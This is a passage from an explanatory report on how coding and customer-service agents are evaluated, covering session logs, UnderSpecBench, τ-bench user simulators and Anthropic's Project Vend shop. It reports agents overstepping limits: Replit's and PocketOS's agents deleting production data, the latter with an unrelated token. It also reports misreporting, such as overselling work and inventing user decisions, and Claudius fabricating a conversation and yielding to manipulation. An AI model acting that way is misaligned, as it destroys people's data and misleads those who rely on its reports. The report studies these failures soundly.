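SWE-chat records a session only if it leads to a commit, so it leaves out sessions in which the user gave up and threw away all the agent's work. The recorded sessions scored an average of 73.2 for success. If abandoned sessions made up 20% of all sessions, recorded and unrecorded, and each scored zero, the average would fall to 58.6. Nobody knows the real percentage. Both collections also come from people who chose to publish their logs, and contain nothing from private company code.

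Developers don't notice some failures, so they never object to them in the logs. One way to find these failures is to check the agent's claims against the rest of the transcript. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research organisation Transluce used a language model to look for "overselling", meaning statements that would give a reasonable user too favourable a picture of the work. It found severe cases in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. In one, a tool for asking the user questions returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented a choice each time and saved these as the user's decisions.

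The session study's 22.58% is a share of complaints. Converted to a common base, it comes to about 18 false reports per 100 sessions, which is still ten times Transluce's figure. Transluce counts a case as severe only if the behaviour was blatant or had serious consequences, and it excludes honest mistakes. For example, an agent that listed a menu link as "verified working" on a page it couldn't open was counted as overselling, but not as a severe case.

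Checking the committed code can reveal problems that neither the user nor the agent mentioned. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known security weaknesses, on each project before and after every commit. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 possible weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for code written jointly and 0.12 for code written by people alone. These automatic warnings are unconfirmed, and a third of them concern a single setting in automated build scripts. The three groups may also contain different kinds of projects. But the agents' lines in these commits all count as successes in the survival rate, because they were committed.

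## Deleted production databases and the problem of vague requests

Lasting damage was rare in the session logs, but one deletion can stop a company's work. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent reportedly destroyed data despite an explicit ban on changes. In April 2026, an agent working for the software company PocketOS guessed that a deletion would affect only a test system and wiped the company's live database.

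### Replit: destructive commands during a freeze

Replit's agent builds and runs applications from instructions in plain language. It reportedly ran "unauthorized destructive commands" during a code freeze, causing a loss of production data (data from the live system), according to an entry in the public AI Incident Database cited in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

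A code freeze is a period in which nobody may change the software, so the limit was explicit, and a more precise request would probably not have helped. A technical lock on changes during the freeze might have helped, because it works whether or not the agent obeys instructions.

### PocketOS: a staging task that reached production

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes an incident on 24 April 2026. The agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes. When a login credential didn't match, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.

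The agent needed an API token for that, a kind of password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage its web domains, but the token also allowed its holder to delete volumes. A single command deleted the production database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds. The next morning, people came to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. The newest backup Crane could access was three months old, so he spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

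Railway later recovered all the data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains on the company's blog that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site (*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Crane wrote his account before the recovery, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether it was possible.

Ji and colleagues attribute the deletion to an unstated limit, since the user meant the agent to stay in staging but the instruction didn't enforce this. According to Crane, however, the agent had standing rules against guessing and against running destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. The agent clearly broke the first rule when it guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. The second rule covers the deletion only in spirit, because deleting a storage volume isn't a git command. None of the rules that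 Crane quotes mentions the token or the production volume.

Crane calls the agent's explanation a confession. It is useful as a list of the rules the agent had in its instructions. But the agent wrote it afterwards, in response to a question, so it may not describe what led to the deletion.

PocketOS is also not a typical case of a vague request, because the agent didn't have to choose between two readings of the task. It ran into an obstacle and added a deletion that nobody had asked for.

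### Tokens, delays and backups

The hosting set-up allowed a bad guess to cause an outage. Crane complains that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and that PocketOS's token covered the whole account because the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging would probably have prevented this deletion. But Abdelwahab describes these narrower tokens as restricting where a token can be used, without restricting the actions it can take there. A token for managing production domains might therefore still have been able to delete production data, which supports part of Crane's complaint.

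People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but programs that used the API did not. According to Crane, Railway's chief executive responded that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." But the API's behaviour was documented. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked about a volume deleted on 13 April, and an employee answered that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent.

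The chief executive may have been thinking of Railway's own assistant. Abdelwahab describes continuous tests of that assistant, which must present deletions for review before they take effect. Those tests are not evidence of how another company's agent behaves when it has a token and direct access to the API.

Within days, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API and the backups. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that the two companies are working together on further improvements. The delay gives people time to notice a wrong guess, but it doesn't make an agent less likely to guess.

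### One task in 32 wordings

Incidents can't show how often agents guess, because nobody counts the guesses that turn out well. Ji and colleagues built UnderSpecBench to measure this under controlled conditions. It contains 69 families of tasks from running and maintaining software, each based on a documented incident, a security flaw or the known behaviour of a tool. For each family, they wrote one fully explicit instruction and derived 31 variants from it, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The environment and the correct action stay the same within a family, so differences in how agents respond to its variants come from the wording.

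In one family, the agent must delete a temporary branch (a parallel version of the code) from a shared project. An explicit instruction might be "Delete the branch tmp-login in the sandbox project." The wordings in the table are illustrations, not the benchmark's own prompts.

| What varies | Levels | Example of a changed instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Intent: how clear the action is | 4 | "Sort out the branch tmp-login in the sandbox project." |
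| Target: how clear the object is | 4 | "Delete the old login branch in the sandbox project." |
| Reach: how far a mistake would spread | 2 | "Delete the branch tmp-login in the project every team releases from." |

Combining all the levels gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 wordings.

Suppose the user asks an agent to delete "the old login branch", meaning tmp-login, but the project has three branches that fit that description. The grader compares the environment before and after the run and records whether the agent performed the intended action, touched a wrong object or went beyond the necessary scope. An agent oversteps if it does either of the last two, and a run is a safe success if the agent performs the intended action without overstepping. An agent that deletes a colleague's branch instead has touched a wrong object, so it oversteps. One that deletes all three branches has performed the intended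 action but still overstepped. If the agent stops to ask which branch the user means, the run counts as neither a safe success nor an overstep.

### Half of all runs or half of all actions

The paper's abstract gives the share of runs that crossed at least one boundary as 55.8% to 67.8%, depending on the agent. The introduction gives the same range for runs in which the agent acted. The detailed results fit only the second version. Every run with an action is either a safe success or an overstep, so the share is

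oversteps / (safe successes + oversteps).

For Claude Code this is 27.0 / (21.4 + 27.0), or 55.8%. As a share of all runs, oversteps range from 27.0% to 46.3%.

| Harness and model | Acted | Safe success | Overstepped | Overstepped, if it acted | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 58% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
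| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |

The paper also gives rates of uncompleted runs, which it defines as runs in which none of the three signals is true. Those rates can't be right under that definition, because adding them to the rates of safe successes and oversteps gives at least 115%.

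The agents differed much more in how often they acted than in the share of their actions that overstepped. DeepSeek-v4 hardly ever asked and had the most oversteps, but it also had the most safe successes, so a leaderboard that counted only safe successes would rank it first.

An unclear target caused by far the most harm. When the instruction named the object precisely, 67.9% of the agents' actions were safe successes. With the vaguest descriptions, 8.6% were, and 75.1% affected the wrong object. Unclear intent lowered the share of safe successes from 50.9% to 29.4%. Agents can often work out what to do with a clearly named object, but when several objects fit the description, they cannot tell from the environment which one the user means.

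How far the damage could spread made almost no difference to what agents did. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared or production ones, and refused in 0.5% and 1.0%, respectively. Ji and colleagues conclude that agents don't become more careful when more is at stake. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because the vaguer requests also contain hints that the system is in production, so the test doesn't fully separate danger from vagueness. The environment also stays the same, so an agent that inspects it will find nothing to confirm that the danger is greater.

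Agents went beyond the necessary scope most often in tasks that involve shared controls. The rate was 59.8% for deployment and traffic and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring, compared with at most 37.6% elsewhere. Changing a traffic rule can affect services outside the request, whereas deleting a branch affects only that branch. For deployment tasks, the benchmark also has to imitate tools that are too large to run in the test, which may explain some of the difference.

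### What the 56% to 68% leaves out

The benchmark ran all agents without confirmation prompts. With prompts, a person could have stopped some of the oversteps, although Claude Code users approve 93% of such requests, according to an Anthropic figure cited by Ji and colleagues. A real workplace also has clues that the test lacks, such as a colleague's message about which branch is finished. These differences would tend to make the rates lower in deployment, although Ji and colleagues call their rates a "lower-bound stress test".

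The rates also depend on the mix of prompt wordings. Only a quarter of the prompts name the target precisely, and agents would overstep less often at a company whose staff usually do. But even when the target was fully named, agents exceeded the necessary scope in 31.4% of their actions. That figure includes prompts with unclear intent, so it isn't the error rate for fully clear instructions.

The benchmark counts every overstep equally, although its tasks range from labelling a problem report to changing how long a company keeps its logs. Four of the five set-ups used small, cheap models. The PocketOS agent ran on a much stronger model, so better models can still guess, but the benchmark doesn't show how often the best current ones do. The benchmark also tests how agents interpret a request, whereas the PocketOS agent made a deletion on its own initiative that nobody had requested. The overstep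 rates therefore don't estimate the risk of that kind of incident.

### Why most benchmarks remove vague tasks

A grader that runs tests needs a single standard of success. If "the old login branch" could mean three branches and the tests accept only one, an agent that chooses another fails even though it followed the instruction. Benchmark builders therefore drop such tasks, as OpenAI did when it selected tasks for SWE-bench Verified, or add the missing detail, as in the repair of SWE-bench Pro. Either way, the agent no longer has to notice that the request lacks necessary information.

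Restoring that uncertainty is harder than putting the rejected tasks back. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses shorter, vaguer summaries that GPT-4o wrote of the 500 clear issues in SWE-bench Verified. It does not use naturally vague issues because they have no verified complete versions, so researchers could not tell how an agent would have done with the missing information. The summaries leave out more code and error messages than naturally vague issues do, so they probably exaggerate the problem.

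Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information more selectively. They examined 112 issues that OpenAI's reviewers had rated as seriously incomplete and sorted the missing information into six kinds, such as error messages or steps to reproduce the problem. They then had GPT-5 rewrite clear issues to leave out one to three of these kinds. On 700 such rewrites, an agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

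Missing error information was most strongly associated with failure, though the margins of error overlap. The paper argues that the details users omit most often are not the ones that matter most, but its text and table disagree about which omission is most common. The text gives 65% for expected behaviour and 33% for error information, while the table reverses these figures. If the table is right, error information is both the detail users omit most often and the one whose absence is most strongly associated with failure.

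### Making agents ask

Agents in the SWE-chat sessions rarely asked for clarification. Ambig-SWE tested how much agents could gain from asking more. Six models worked on the issues under three conditions: with the full text, with only the vague summary, and with the summary plus a simulated user. The simulated user was another language model that had the full text and used it to answer questions. In the third condition, the instructions required the models to ask questions.

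Asking questions raised success by up to 74% compared with using the summary alone. This is a relative increase, so a model that solved 20% of the issues from the summary would solve at most about 35% by asking. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full text, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

The simulated user was more helpful than many real ones. It always replied, and it knew which files needed changing, while people who report bugs often don't. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 59.5% of the issues where it had obtained file locations and 37.9% of the others, but it obtained them for only 9% of the issues, so they can have added only about two percentage points to its overall result. Some models may also have filled gaps in the summaries from memory, because the original fixes are public. This would have the opposite effect, making asking look less useful than it is.

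When asking was optional, most models were bad at deciding when to ask. When told only that it could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44% of the vague issues. When the instructions stressed that questions were critical to success, it still asked none on 18% of the vague issues, and it asked needlessly on 3% of the complete ones. Qwen 3 Coder, which was about as good at coding, never asked under any of the instructions. Once encouraged to ask, Llama 3.1 did so on almost every issue, complete or not.

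These models date from 2025 or earlier, but UnderSpecBench shows a similar spread among newer ones. It also suggests that the harness matters. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex harness and in 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing a plan. Ji and colleagues suspect that a dedicated tool for asking questions explains the difference, but they haven't tested this.

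### The cost of too many questions

Each question takes the user's time, and many have no useful answer. In their second study, Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-5 and a smaller version of it write questions about vague issues. As the number of questions grew, the success rate stopped rising and the share of questions that could be answered from the full issue fell.

They then trained a small model, CLARITI, to write only the questions, while a separate agent did the coding. The training rewarded questions that weren't redundant or generic, that the user could probably answer, and that concerned the kinds of information most closely linked to success. On 250 vague issues, the agent solved 22.4% without asking anything and 41.6% when given the full text. It solved 35.6% with GPT-5's questions, which averaged 5.1 per issue, and 36.8% with CLARITI's, which averaged 3.0. That three-issue difference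 could easily be chance, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions.

For a bug that put unwanted spaces into PDF files, GPT-5 asked the user to find out whether the spaces were explicit or came from the typesetting program. CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output. On another issue, CLARITI asked no questions, while GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't have answered.

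Vijayvargiya and colleagues also argue that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's instructions. When they trained a version without the reward for answerable questions, its success rate fell to 24.4%, barely better than not asking. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, which seems too little to explain the drop. An early version of CLARITI had a slightly higher share (38%) and solved just 24.2% of tasks, so the number and content of the questions must matter as well.

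### The rules that agents don't ask about

Asking for clarification works best when the agent can tell that something is missing. In October 2026, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 tasks, each in one complete version and six incomplete ones. In the incomplete versions, the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or left out. Constraints are rules about what the agent may do, such as a ban on opening secret files. Five recent models ran in each of four harnesses, three times per version, for a total of 20,160 runs.

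A run succeeds only if the agent completes the task and follows every constraint, including those it was never told about.

| Version of the task | Completed | Success | Estimated success if someone answered the agent's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% | not applicable |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
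| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Nobody actually answered the agents' questions. Wherever an agent asked one, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of that run with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version. If C is 1 when the agent asked and 0 when it didn't, J is its actual success and F its success rate with complete information, the estimated gain is the average of

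C × (F − J).

The gain averages about 15 percentage points for unclear goals, 8 for unclear context and 3 for unclear constraints. The method assumes that one question recovers all the missing information, but a hurried user may leave some of it out of the reply.

The formula suggests that the gain for constraints was small because agents rarely asked about them, not because the answers didn't help. When the constraints were missing, J was zero in every run, so the gain of 3.2 points is the share of runs with a question multiplied by F. If F is close to the overall average of 76.5%, agents asked in only about 4% of these runs, compared with about a third when the goal was missing. Under the same assumption, agents that always asked would reach 76.5% in both cases.

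An agent has a reason to ask about a missing goal because it can't finish the task without one, but it can finish without noticing that it was never told about a rule. In UnderSpecBench, too, agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but hardly more often when a mistake would have spread further.

When the constraints were stated, the agents followed them in 98.7% of runs. This is far better than the session logs suggest, since broken instructions were the most common complaint there. But the logs contain only episodes in which something went wrong, while AM-Bench's tasks have a five-minute limit and all the rules in place from the start. When the constraints were missing, compliance fell to 4.7%. This isn't a measure of how often agents break unwritten rules at work, because Huang and colleagues deliberately gave them tools that lead to forbidden data or actions.

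Huang and colleagues advise users to state first what the agent may do and which data it may access, which would help with limits the user can foresee. At PocketOS, nobody could have written a rule against using a token for web domains to delete a database, because nobody knew it could. The agent saw no reason to ask because it assumed the deletion would affect only staging. Ji and colleagues therefore also recommend a check outside the agent, where the operating system intercepts destructive commands and blocks them or waits for a person's approval. On the agent's own computer, such a check would have to recognise that an ordinary web request was a deletion. Railway could enforce the limit more directly, since every deletion has to pass through its servers.

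## Simulated customers and real ones: τ-bench and Anthropic's shop

Benchmarks for customer service depend heavily on simulated users, because most of the work is conversation. Two research teams have checked these simulators by having people play the customer on τ-bench. In one study, an agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, but in up to 77.8% with a simulator. Anthropic went further and let an agent run a small shop, where customers had no script and wanted things for themselves.

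### How a τ-bench task works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which also introduced pass^k, has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. In one shop task, a language model plays Mei Davis, a customer who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. Its instructions are to mention the return and the exchange together, ask how much money each would save, and choose the larger saving if it can't have both. They also describe her as in debt, sad and very brief.

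The agent does not see these instructions. It has tools for looking up and changing orders, and a written policy that allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. It therefore has to find out what she wants, work out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, and refuse one of the two.

When the conversation ends, the grader calculates

r = r_action × r_output.

The first factor is 1 if the database exactly matches the expected one, which here means the agent returned the bottle and changed nothing else. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the two required amounts. If either factor is 0, the agent fails.

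τ-bench's grading only works if each task has a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times, checked those with low success rates for ambiguity, and reworded the customer's instructions until they found none. The agent still has to find out what the customer wants, but the customer always wants something definite, and the policy allows only one way to handle it.

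The grader also misses some broken rules. An agent that returns the bottle without asking for confirmation violates the policy but still gets full marks. In 2024, when Yao and colleagues removed the policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its success rate on the shop tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. On the airline tasks, where the rules are less intuitive, it fell from 33.2% to 10.8%.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated customer makes mistakes, such as accepting a lamp without checking whether it has the right features. They argue that real customers also differ in skill and knowledge, and that agents have to cope with this. That defence is only convincing if the simulator makes roughly the same mistakes as real customers.

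### 451 people in place of the simulator

To find out, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States for a Carnegie Mellon University study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. The recruits played the customers in all 165 tasks and chatted with an agent running on GPT-5.2. Three different people did each task, which made 495 conversations. The team then ran the same agent with 31 language models as customers.

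People wrote less than GPT-4o and were less polite. When the agent asked one participant for a name and postcode, the participant replied "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in two full sentences and finished the task in three turns, while the participant took eight. Of people's messages, 29.0% were three words or fewer and 15.3% contained polite words. For GPT-4o, the figures were 1.0% and 49.0%.

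Simulators also gave information earlier. In a comparison on 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini wrote 43% of its words in its first two messages, compared with 32% for people. When a conversation went badly, people tended to repeat themselves or complain, while simulators more often suggested an alternative, such as trying a different email address. GPT-4o suggested alternatives in 19.1% of its messages, and people did so in 8.4% of theirs. The evidence on reactions is weaker than the evidence on length, because the team counted certain words and phrases in all messages without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake.

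To compare simulators overall, Zhou and colleagues scored each behaviour by

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H),

where M is the simulator's rate and H is the rate for people. Equal rates score 100. For very short messages, GPT-4o scores 100 × 2 × 1.0 / 30.0, or about 7. The team averaged such scores into four groups: style, information, clarification and reactions to errors. Two further scores measure how closely the agent's success rates and the customers' ratings match those with people. The average of all six is the User-Sim Index. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0. Different groups of people, compared with each other in the same way, reached 92.7.

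| Who played the customer | User-Sim Index | Style score | Average gap in success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 92.7 | 87.4 | 8.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 45.1 | 11.9 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.7 | 51.6 | 11.1 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 47.3 | 17.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9 | 38.4 | 8.6 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7 | 44.1 | 10.1 points |

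The last column shows how far the agent's success rate with each simulator differed from its success rate with people, averaged over five levels of task difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Flash has one of the lower scores on the index, but the agent's success rate with it is almost as close to the rate with people as the rates with two groups of people are to each other. GPT-5.1 behaves more like a person overall but gives a much less accurate success rate. Someone who wants a realistic benchmark score should look at the success rates directly instead of choosing the simulator with the highest index. Zhou and colleagues also advise reporting the parts of the index separately. More than 40% of the difference between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people, for example, comes from style.

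Newer models did not reliably make better simulators, and four models trained to imitate users or sound human did worse than the best general ones. A more detailed prompt, which told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back, lowered its overall index from 70.9 to 64.6. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But the model expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and the share of its messages with long dashes rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 1.7% for people.

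### Hard tasks, moderate tasks and dialect

A second study, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the direction of the error depends on the task. The team had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria work on 18 of the shop tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o. To choose the tasks, the team first ran all the shop tasks five times with a simulated customer, then picked three tasks for each number of successful runs, from zero to five.

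The agent's average success rate with the simulator was therefore 50% by design, but with participants in the United States it was 45.2%. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of these participants on the tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, and with 39.0% on the tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulator runs (60%). Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulators understate success on the hardest tasks and overstate it on moderately difficult ones.

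Part of the result for the hardest tasks comes from how the team selected them. These tasks had failed all five earlier runs, so their success rate could only stay at zero or rise, and some tasks will fail five times through bad luck. If the true success rates of all tasks were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, tasks that had failed five times would still succeed in about 14% of new runs with the same simulator, which is almost half of the 30.8%. Luck explains much less of the drop on the moderate tasks, which would succeed in 57% of new runs under the same assumption. However, each level has only three tasks, so one unusual task could make a large difference.

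Within the United States, the agent also succeeded more often with white speakers of Standard American English (50.6% of conversations) than with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). The difference remained after the team accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was larger among participants aged 55 or older (52.1% compared with 33.4%), although only 22 of the African American Vernacular English speakers were in that age group. The team can't attribute the difference to dialect alone, because it recruited the two groups by race as well as dialect.

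A benchmark with a single simulator would not reveal this. Its 50% almost exactly matches the first group's average, so the agent would look well tested even though it served the second group worse. Differences between young participants in different countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

### Why agents do worse with people

Zhou and colleagues think simulators put agents in an "easy mode" by volunteering information, cooperating when the agent makes a mistake and never getting really frustrated. Agents did succeed more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. The 77.8% is the highest success rate with any of these simulators, so the 14-point difference from people is larger than the typical gap.

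Early information may matter less than this explanation suggests. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) had seven simulators talk to the same agent, based on GPT-5.5, on 375 tasks from newer versions of τ-bench. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending only on which model played the customer. The simulators were instructed to wait until the agent asked for information, and their most common mistake was giving it too early. When they did, success was about four percentage points lower on average, though the effect was positive about as often as negative. In successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call when it got information early.

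The conversations with and without early information concerned different tasks, so this comparison isn't a controlled experiment. Claude Opus 4.8 also both wrote and applied the rules for judging the simulators. Still, the result makes cooperation and obedience to the script more likely reasons for the higher scores than early information. When a simulator lost track of its goal, which happened less often, the success rate fell by about 52 points. Jain and Sandhu found that 24.4% of successful conversations contained at least one departure from the customer's instructions, so a good score doesn't show that the simulated customer followed its instructions.

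People also depart from their instructions. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the participant and 24.5% to the agent. With simulators, they attributed 40.0% to the simulated customer and 48.9% to the agent. Some of the drop in success with people therefore probably comes from participants who misunderstood their instructions or followed only some of them, which left the database in a state the grader didn't expect.

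It is debatable whether such cases should count against the agent. If a real customer decides to keep the office chair after all, the agent hasn't failed, because she has no hidden instructions to violate. But if she gives the wrong order number, a good agent should notice. Zhou and colleagues removed conversations in which a language model judged that the participant had played the role badly or answered the survey carelessly. This probably raised the 63.6%, because participants who ignore their instructions are unlikely to reach the expected result.

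Each of the three studies measured success with a single agent in its main experiments, so they show that a simulator can give the wrong success rate but not whether it ranks competing agents incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents first, then checking the ranking with people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks.

### What the participants thought of the service

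After each conversation in the Carnegie Mellon study, the participant said whether the agent had completed the task. Participants reported success in 70.6% of the conversations that the grader failed. Of those it passed, they called 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful, so they reported full success in at most 67%. The grader's verdict therefore barely predicted whether a participant thought the task had succeeded. Ratings of efficiency, how human the agent seemed and overall performance were also almost the same whether the grader passed or failed the conversation.

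That doesn't mean the grader was usually wrong. A customer can't see the database, so she may not notice that the agent has ordered the wrong replacement, and she may be pleased with a refund that the shop's policy forbids. When participants reported that the agent had refused a request because of the policy and explained this clearly, the grader passed the agent in 81% of cases. The company would want both assessments, since the grader's concerns its rules and accounts, and the customers' concerns their willingness to come back. Zhou and colleagues also point to known errors in τ-bench's tasks and grading, which could account for some of the disagreement.

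The simulated customer's ratings aren't a good substitute for people's. On a scale with only three steps, GPT-5.1 rated the agent 1.11 points higher than people did for seeming human, but it was slightly stricter than people about whether the task had succeeded.

The participants' judgements are limited too, because the people in both studies were paid to play customers. They had no money at stake in the order, so they had less reason than a real buyer to check the details, get angry or give up. A real customer may also invent a story to get a discount, but the participants had no reason to cheat, and *Lost in Simulation* instructed its participants not to make up information.

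### Vending-Bench and the shop in Anthropic's office

Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, created Vending-Bench, a test in which language models run a simulated vending machine business. In 2025 it worked with Anthropic on a real counterpart, in which a Claude agent nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office (*Project Vend*, Anthropic, 2025). The shop lost money in the first phase and did much better in the second.

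Anthropic's reports on the two phases don't include a Vending-Bench score to compare with the shop's accounts, so the size of the gap is unknown. Even if they did, a difference in profit would depend on the goods and the customers as well as the agent. A more informative question is which of the shop's problems only real customers could have exposed.

The first phase used Claude Sonnet 3.7. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claudius decided what to sell, set the prices and talked to customers through Slack, a workplace chat program. Parts of the business were still simulated. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose email tool couldn't reach anyone outside the experiment.

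Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business. The table shows some of the agent's mistakes and the later changes most relevant to them.

| Mistake in the first phase | The customers' part in it | Relevant change in the second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Sold tungsten cubes for less than they cost | Employees asked for the cubes, but the agent priced them without research | The agent could always see what it had paid, and had to check prices before making an offer |
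| Gave away discounts and free items | Employees bargained with it | Stricter prompts and a second agent as manager |
| Told customers to pay into an account it had invented | None | A tool for creating payment links |
| Ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online | A customer made the offer | None specific to this mistake |

The cubes caused the sharpest fall in the shop's value. Claudius also offered an employee discount, which one employee pointed out was pointless because nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

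A simulator could have exposed the pricing mistakes and the invented account, because they didn't depend on anyone trying to fool the agent. But the discounts came from customers who kept asking until they got what they wanted, which the polite simulated customers on τ-bench rarely do. A benchmark designer could program a simulator to haggle, but would first have to anticipate the problem.

On 31 March 2025, without anyone trying to provoke it, Claudius also invented a conversation with Sarah, an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. After a real employee pointed this out, it claimed to have signed a contract in person at the address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this behavior. The agent had been running for a long time, and its instructions were wrong about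 some facts of its situation, so real customers are only one of several possible causes.

### What changed in the second phase

For the second phase, Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It also gave the agent a customer database, better access to the web and more information about its stock. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses mostly stopped. Because these changes overlapped, the profits don't show how much of the improvement came from the newer models.

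Anthropic thinks compulsory procedures were among the changes that helped most. Claudius had to look up prices and delivery times before answering a request, so it quoted higher prices and later delivery dates, but both were more realistic. This improvement came from the set-up and might have helped the older model too, but nobody tested Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools and procedures.

Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved after the manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, arrived. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have become profitable despite Cash's management.

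The customers also changed. Employees had grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals, so the software may not account for all of the drop in discounts. A benchmark avoids this problem because its simulated customers behave the same way for each version of the agent.

The clearest sign that customers matter comes from within the second phase. With the newer models and better tools, Claudius handled ordinary purchases well, but employees could still lead it astray:

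- It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of a large delivery of onions in January, until another employee pointed out that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts.
- After a report of shoplifting, it tried to hire the employee who had reported it as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.
- In a vote on a name for the manager, it accepted one person's unsupported claim about how a whole department had voted. It then announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive.

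These examples suggest that better models and tools improved the agent's handling of ordinary business more than its resistance to manipulation. But the examples are a selection of memorable failures, and Anthropic doesn't report how many manipulation attempts the agent resisted, so we can't calculate a failure rate from them. The onion contract also shows ignorance of an obscure law more than weakness under pressure.

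Anthropic's employees were not typical shoppers either. They knew how language models work and enjoyed testing this one, so an ordinary office might have caused fewer problems. Anthropic also let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try the set-ups from both phases, to get a harsher test from outsiders. The reporters found ways to get products for free, and Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) describes the agent as quickly manipulated. Anthropic's report does not compare how the two set-ups performed with the same reporters, a comparison that could have separated the software's improvement from the change in customers.

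### Andon Market

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a public shop in San Francisco. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, an agent called Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna also chooses the products and sets the prices, while human employees greet customers and restock the shelves.

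The first problems were with employees' schedules and large, unnecessary orders, including the candles in the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Unlike the discounts in Anthropic's office, these mistakes don't seem to have required a customer to trick the agent, and they could in principle occur in a simulated business too. Scheduling is a newer difficulty because the agent now manages people whose working hours depend on its decisions.

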